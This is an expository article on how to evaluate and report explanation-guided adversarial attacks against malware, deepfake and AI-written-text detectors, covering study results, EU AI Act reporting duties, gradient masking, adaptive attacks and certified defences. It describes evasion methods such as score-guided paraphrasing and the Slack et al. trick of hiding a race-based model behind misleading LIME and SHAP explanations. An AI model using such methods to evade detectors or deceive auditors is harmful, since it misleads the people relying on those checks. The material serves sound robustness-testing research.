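Researchers shouldn't pool results from different detectors, inputs and attack seeds as if they were independent. Suppose they train three detectors, attack each on 1,000 inputs with five attack seeds, and get average success rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. Treating the 15,000 results as independent gives an average of 60% with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But a claim about the training method rests on only three detectors, and a 95% interval based on their averages has a margin of about 25 points.

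### What a report should state

European law also treats accuracy and resistance to evasion separately. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Robustness in this article means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Evasion attacks come under cybersecurity, which includes, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

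Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to evasion "robustness", so a robustness test under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act may not be what they would expect. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a success rate, a budget or a denominator. Under it, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

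These requirements do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A malware scanner isn't high-risk merely because it uses machine learning, but a detector of AI-written text might be if a school used it to judge students.

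Whether or not the law applies, a reader needs the following details to interpret an attack result:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of malicious inputs, number flagged before the attack, number the attack could change, and any dropped inputs with the reason |
| Threshold | How and on which data the researchers chose it, and the resulting false positive rate |
| Attacker | Access to the detector, permitted changes, and tries and queries per input |
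| Success | Number of evasions and the denominator at every budget, with detection rates before and after the attack |
| Smallest change | Median among flagged inputs, and the number never evaded |
| Groups | Counts and success rates for each malware family, domain or text type |
| Comparison | Results of a random control or another attack on the same inputs, with a paired test |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, number of attack seeds and number of retrained detectors |
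| Records | The result of every attack and run on each input |

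## What do a high and a low success rate each show?

An explanation-guided attack can fail because the detector withstood it or because the explanation pointed to the wrong features. If it succeeds, it exposes a weakness in the detector and suggests that the explanation was informative. Some researchers therefore use the success rate to judge detectors, and others to judge explanations.

### One experiment, two measurements

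Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, used such attacks to grade explanations. They used eight methods to explain the verdicts of one detector of faked faces. For each fake, they divided the picture into segments, ranked the segments by average attribution, and attacked only the top one, two or three. The attack uses only the detector's scores. It makes small random changes, estimates from the scores which pixel changes make the image look more real to the detector, and repeats this up to 50 times, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255.

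Four of the methods, LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE, hide or blur parts of an image and record how the score changes. A face with a blank patch is unlike the training data, so the score may change only because the picture is odd. The researchers therefore made a version of each method that fills the hidden parts from a slightly altered copy of the image designed to fool the detector.

The table gives the share of fakes that the detector still caught after the attack on the top three segments. Each column is a different way of making fakes, with 1,270 images:

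| Ranking of segments | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| LIME, modified | 20.5% | 39.2% | 37.8% | 5.6% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| SHAP, modified | 24.9% | 48.2% | 43.0% | 12.9% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| SOBOL, modified | 38.3% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 15.2% |
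| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| RISE, modified | 61.8% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 32.2% |

Within a column, only the explanation varies, and Tsigos and colleagues treat a larger fall in accuracy as the sign of a better explanation. A security tester who used only RISE on the DeepFakes images would report that the detector still caught 69% of them, while one who used only modified LIME would report 21%. Both would be testing the same detector, so the lower figure is the better measure of its weakness. When an attacker may make changes of this size in any three segments, the detector can reliably catch at most 20.5% of these fakes, and choosing the best ranking for each image might lower that limit further.

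The ranking of the methods isn't fixed. The modification made RISE better on two kinds of fakes and worse on the other two. On the DeepFakes images, SOBOL did better than SHAP when the attack could alter one segment, but worse when it could alter three.

Tsigos and colleagues didn't attack randomly chosen segments, so their figures rank the explanations but don't show how much better any of them is than random choice. The modified methods may also have an advantage, because they use the same kind of attack as the test. The researchers reply that the methods' attack alters the whole image, while the test's alters only the top segments. But a segment could rank high because it is easy to attack, even if it contributed little to the original verdict. The test therefore measures how useful an explanation is for this attack, which may differ from its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects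 what the detector's output depends on.

### Varying one thing at a time

The success rate depends on the detector, the explanation and the change made to the chosen features. To learn about one of them, an evaluator has to hold the others fixed:

| Question | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation is more informative? | Detector, inputs, budget and replacement rule | The ranking, including a random one |
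| Which kind of change works better? | Detector, inputs and chosen features | What replaces those features |
| Which detector is easier to evade? | Inputs, false positive rate and budget | The detector, using the best of several attacks on each input |

A comparison of two detectors can be unfair even when it uses the same explanation method on both, because the method may explain one well and the other badly. Running several attacks on each input reduces this problem.

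### Faithfulness and stability in text detectors

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) found such differences between detectors. They tested SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which looks for a few words whose presence is usually enough to produce the verdict, on three detectors. Two were versions of the language model RoBERTa, one trained on ChatGPT's answers and the other on text from the older model GPT-2. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training on labelled texts.

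For one test of faithfulness, they shuffled sentences by people and by ChatGPT into mixed documents and ran the detectors on them. If a detector labels a mixture AI-written, the word with the highest attribution should come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. The table shows how often this worked, counting both verdicts:

| Detector | Accuracy | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
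| RoBERTa, ChatGPT answers | 99% | 81.2% | 60.5% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa, GPT-2 text | 92% | 63.1% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| DetectGPT | 74% | 63.5% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Average | | 69.2% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 56.5% |

LIME's explanations were about as good as SHAP's for DetectGPT but worse than random for the GPT-2 detector. If a LIME-guided attack failed more often against the GPT-2 detector than against DetectGPT, the poor explanations could be the reason.

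The second test gave a different result. The researchers masked up to ten of the highest-ranked words in documents that the detectors had labelled correctly. This changed the verdict for 50.4% of documents with SHAP, 46.9% with LIME and 28.3% with Anchor. Masking randomly chosen words changed it for 51.2%. Ten words is a lot in a text of 50 to 150 words, so the detectors may have reacted to the gaps rather than to which words were missing.

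Schoenegger and colleagues point out that a ranking can do well on one test but not the other. The word-removal test favors rankings suited to removing words one after another, while a Shapley value averages a word's effect over many combinations. This may also partly explain why Mohammadi and colleagues evaded text detectors more often with LIME than with SHAP, although SHAP was more faithful in the mixed documents.

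The researchers explained each document five times and measured how well the explanations agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. LIME scored 0.136 and Anchor 0.160. SHAP averaged 0.695 and gave identical results every time for the two RoBERTa detectors. Because LIME's explanations agreed so little, an attack that fails after one of them might succeed after another. LIME used at most 1,000 altered copies of each text, to match SHAP's running time, and more copies might make its explanations more consistent.

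People who choose the changes themselves can be misled too. In a study with 36 participants, the accuracy with which those who saw LIME's explanations predicted a detector's verdicts fell from 74.1% to 64.4%. But they rated LIME as more useful than participants rated the other two methods.

### Did the chosen changes cause the evasion?

Amich and Eshete examined whether an attacker's changes were the ones that pushed the verdict towards harmless. Five of their eight models were malware detectors trained on recordings of what Windows programs did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. These five represented each program as a list of 1,549 yes-or-no features, such as whether it called a certain system function. Two more malware detectors used EMBER's features, and the eighth model recognised handwritten digits.

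The attacker knew which features the models used but nothing else about them. For the sandbox features, the attack could add features to a malicious program's list but not remove any, and continued until the label flipped. The researchers then computed attributions for the altered input. Let *P* be the number of changed features and *k* the number of classes. For a class *c*, let pos(*c*) be the number of changed features that push towards *c* and neg(*c*) the number that push away from it. If *y* is the correct class, then

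precision = ½ × [average of pos(*c*)/*P* over the *k* − 1 other classes + neg(*y*)/*P*]

error = pos(*y*)/*P*.

With two classes, pushing away from malicious is the same as pushing towards harmless, so the two terms in the brackets are equal. Suppose an attack changes ten features of a malicious file. Afterwards, six push towards harmless, three push towards malicious and one has an attribution of zero, so the precision is 0.6 and the error is 0.3.

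They call a sample highly correlated if it evades the model and has a precision above 0.5. The last two columns below give the share of highly correlated samples and the average error, both for the first attack. The guided attack, which the researchers ran afterwards, changed only features with positive attributions:

| Model | Accuracy before | After first attack | After guided attack | Highly correlated | Average error |
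|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 0% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Sandbox, logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 0% | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| Sandbox, random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 0% | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| Sandbox, decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| Sandbox, extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 0% | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 97.3% | 56.1% | 27.2% | 95.0% | 7.5% |
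| EMBER, neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| Digits, neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% | 44.3% | 49.4% |

Half of the sandbox programs were harmless, so a detector that still labelled those correctly couldn't have an overall accuracy of 6%. The figures after the attacks are therefore probably detection rates on altered malware.

Averaged over the eight models, only 55% of the altered samples were highly correlated, and 36% of the changes pushed the wrong way. The results differed greatly between datasets, with few wrong changes for the two EMBER models and many for the sandbox models.

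It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the 55%. The paper's formula divides the number of highly correlated samples by the number of all altered samples, and only samples that evaded the model can count as highly correlated. LightGBM still caught 56.1% of the altered malware, so its share couldn't be higher than 43.9%, but the paper gives 95.0%. The researchers may have divided by only the samples that evaded the model, or they may have also counted samples that didn't evade it as highly correlated.

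The guided attack lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The share of wrong changes fell from 36% to about 16%, which suggests that avoiding them made the attack stronger. LightGBM had looked fairly robust against the first attack, still catching more than half of the altered malware, but it caught about a quarter under the guided one. These results are all for feature vectors, because Amich and Eshete deliberately left working malware out of their study.

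The random forest shows the limits of these measures. Amich and Eshete call it the most robust model at the level of single features, because most changes to its inputs pushed its prediction away from the one the attacker wanted. Yet every sample evaded it in the guided attack, even though 51% of the changes still worked against the attacker according to LIME. Either the helpful changes outweighed the others, or LIME's explanations of the model were inaccurate.

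The researchers acknowledge that LIME's weighted sum may poorly fit complex models such as random forests. They also warn that small changes to an input can change its explanation without changing the verdict. This sensitivity matters because their measures depend on explaining inputs that an attack has altered.

A high success rate shows that the attack evades the detector on many of the tested inputs, at least in feature space, even if the explanations that guided it are wrong. To find out which changes to an input were necessary, an evaluator can undo them one at a time and see whether the detector flags the input again. This test needs no explanation method, but it can miss changes that substitute for each other.

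### Explanations that someone has manipulated

The maker of a detector may also want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how this could work. The artificial copies with which LIME and SHAP query a model often look different from real data. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise them and built a combined model

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise.

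Here *f* is the model whose reasoning someone wants to hide, and ψ is a model that relies on harmless features. *f* classifies the real inputs, but the explanation mostly describes ψ.

In one experiment, *f* predicted whether defendants would reoffend from their race alone, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. Across all three datasets, the trick worked on 91% to 100% of test records with LIME and on 84% to 100% with SHAP. When ψ used two invented features instead of one, the rate for SHAP fell to between 67% and 71%.

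The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as *f* on all the test records. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with *f* on only 75% to 91%, so it changed some decisions on real records. Both versions rely on a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. On the reoffending data, LIME became very vulnerable once that classifier's F1 score was above 0.8.

Slack and colleagues tested models of crime and credit risk, but the same design could hide which features a malware detector uses. For example, a detector could classify real files by one header field but LIME's artificial copies by file size. A LIME-guided attack would then change the file size and fail, even though changing the header field would have worked. If random changes to real files evade a detector more often than guided ones, the evaluator has a reason to distrust the explanation.

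### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

A low success rate may also mean that the attacker made the wrong kind of change. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that simple paraphrasing made some detectors more likely to catch AI-written text. When they used a detector's scores to guide the paraphrasing, detection fell sharply. An evaluator who tried only simple paraphrasing could have concluded that those detectors were robust to paraphrasing in general.

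Attacks that use gradients can also fail because of gradient masking, which Mollard and colleagues suspected in their FGSM tests. Suppose a detector rounds every input value to one decimal place before it computes a score. If a value is 0.34, a tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.3, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose which way to move the value. But raising the value to 0.36 changes the rounded value to 0.4, which may be enough to evade the detector. This form of masking, called an obfuscated gradient, blocks the attack's calculation but doesn't remove the weakness.

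Integrated gradients would fail on this detector too. The slope is zero almost everywhere between the baseline and the input, so every attribution is zero. An evaluator can notice the problem because the attributions should add up to the difference between the detector's scores for the input and the baseline. LIME and SHAP don't need gradients, so rounding alone wouldn't disable them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. When a defence changed its inputs at random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions.

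These are adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed for the particular defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past 13 more defences, even though the defences' designers had generally tried to test them adaptively. The researchers chose the 13 partly for teaching purposes, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails, but it gives readers reason to check what an adaptive attack did as well as whether there was one.

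### Testing claimed defences

Retraining on altered inputs is a common defence, but testing the retrained detector on the old altered files can easily overstate how well it resists attack. Suppose the developers of the invented detector A retrain it on malware that lacks the one feature it relied on, and it now relies on a different feature that 98% of malware has. It catches 98% of the old altered files, but an attacker who computes new attributions can remove the new feature and evade it every time. The developers should therefore repeat the whole attack on the retrained detector, including computing new attributions.

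Other defences try to recognise an attack by its effect on the explanation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) added an autoencoder to a network intrusion detector and trained it to reconstruct the SHAP values of unaltered traffic. The system reports an attack if the reconstruction error for an input's SHAP values is above 0.02.

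The researchers tested it on 10,000 unaltered inputs and 10,000 altered by each of three attacks. DeepFool, the only one not described earlier, repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would reach the decision boundary. For comparison, they used a model described as trained on inputs that FGSM had altered:

| | SHAP-based system | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs wrongly reported | 0.45% | 2.65% |
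| FGSM inputs missed | 0.52% | 10.23% |
| PGD inputs missed | 0% | 7.90% |
| DeepFool inputs missed | 0.96% | 33.51% |

Sharma and colleagues call the share of missed inputs the attack success rate. They made all three attacks against the original intrusion detector, without trying to keep the SHAP values normal. They assume that the attacker has full access to the detector, but they report no attack that also takes the autoencoder into account. Such an attack could look for an altered input *x*′ that minimises

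detector's score(*x*′) + λ × reconstruction error(*x*′)

within the budget, where λ determines how much the second goal counts. It would succeed only if the detector labelled *x*′ harmless and the reconstruction error stayed at or below 0.02. Until someone tries this, the 0.96% describes attackers who don't know about the defence.

An explanation-guided attack that changes one or two features might also be harder to notice than these three attacks, which can change all 39. Under FGSM, for instance, the time between packets rose from 33rd to second in the SHAP ranking. The paper doesn't report how large the changes to the inputs were.

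It is also unclear how the system treats harmless traffic. The method section describes training the autoencoder on SHAP values from malicious traffic only. If the 10,000 unaltered test inputs were also malicious, the 0.45% doesn't show how often harmless traffic would cause a false alarm. An operator needs that figure because the detector labels an intrusion that evades it as harmless, which mixes it in with all the traffic that really is harmless.

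The paper also gives identical SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, which is hard to believe for different attacks. It contradicts itself about whether the comparison model was trained on altered inputs or only on unaltered ones, so that model's 33.51% is weak evidence about what retraining can achieve.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) describes a similar defence for text. The system ranks the words in a text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each mask shifts the language model's internal representation of the text. A small neural network then uses these shifts to decide whether someone has altered the text. On average, masking a word caused a shift about 1.9 times as large in altered texts as in ordinary ones.

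The ratio was nearly the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words, so the instability didn't depend on finding the important ones. They report detection accuracy above 85% against three standard attacks on classifiers of sentiment and news topics. An attacker could try to evade this defence too by favouring replacement words that keep the shifts small. The results for the standard attacks don't show how well the system would detect such texts.

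### Certified bounds

Certificates, the proofs of robustness that Le and Cao computed for small image networks, give a lower limit on robust detection, which attacks can't provide. If an attack evades a detector on 30% of malicious files and certificates cover another 40%, the robust detection rate is between 40% and 70%, because the remaining 30% of files are undecided.

The invented nine-feature detector flags files with at least five features, so a file with seven or more stays flagged after any two are removed. Such files make up 73.8% of malware. The detector is therefore certain to catch at least that share when an attacker may remove two features, whichever explanation or search method the attacker uses.

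Neural networks need more elaborate methods. One option is to divide a file into blocks, classify each block separately, and flag the file if enough blocks look malicious. Suppose a file has 100 blocks and is flagged if at least 50 are classified as malicious. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch no longer than a block can affect at most two blocks, so a file with 52 or more malicious blocks stays flagged whatever the attacker writes. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a design of this kind for malware detectors.

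This argument doesn't cover inserted bytes when the blocks are fixed, because an insertion shifts every byte after it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certified detectors against insertions as well as deletions and replacements. The method classifies many copies of a file, each with some bytes deleted at random, and takes a majority vote. A small edit has limited influence on the vote, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. With MalConv as the underlying detector, the paper reported a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes.

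A certificate for 128 bytes covers only small changes to malware. It doesn't rule out an attack like MalGPT's, whose 10 KB change is 80 times as large.

For text, the budget is often a list of permitted substitutes for each word. Five substitutes for each of 100 words give about 10⁷⁸ versions of the text, too many to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues instead calculated the range of values that the substitutes could produce and tracked that range through the network to the final score. If the whole range of possible scores is on the correct side of the threshold, no combination of substitutes can change the verdict. A paraphrase that reorders the sentences is outside that budget, so the proof doesn't cover it.
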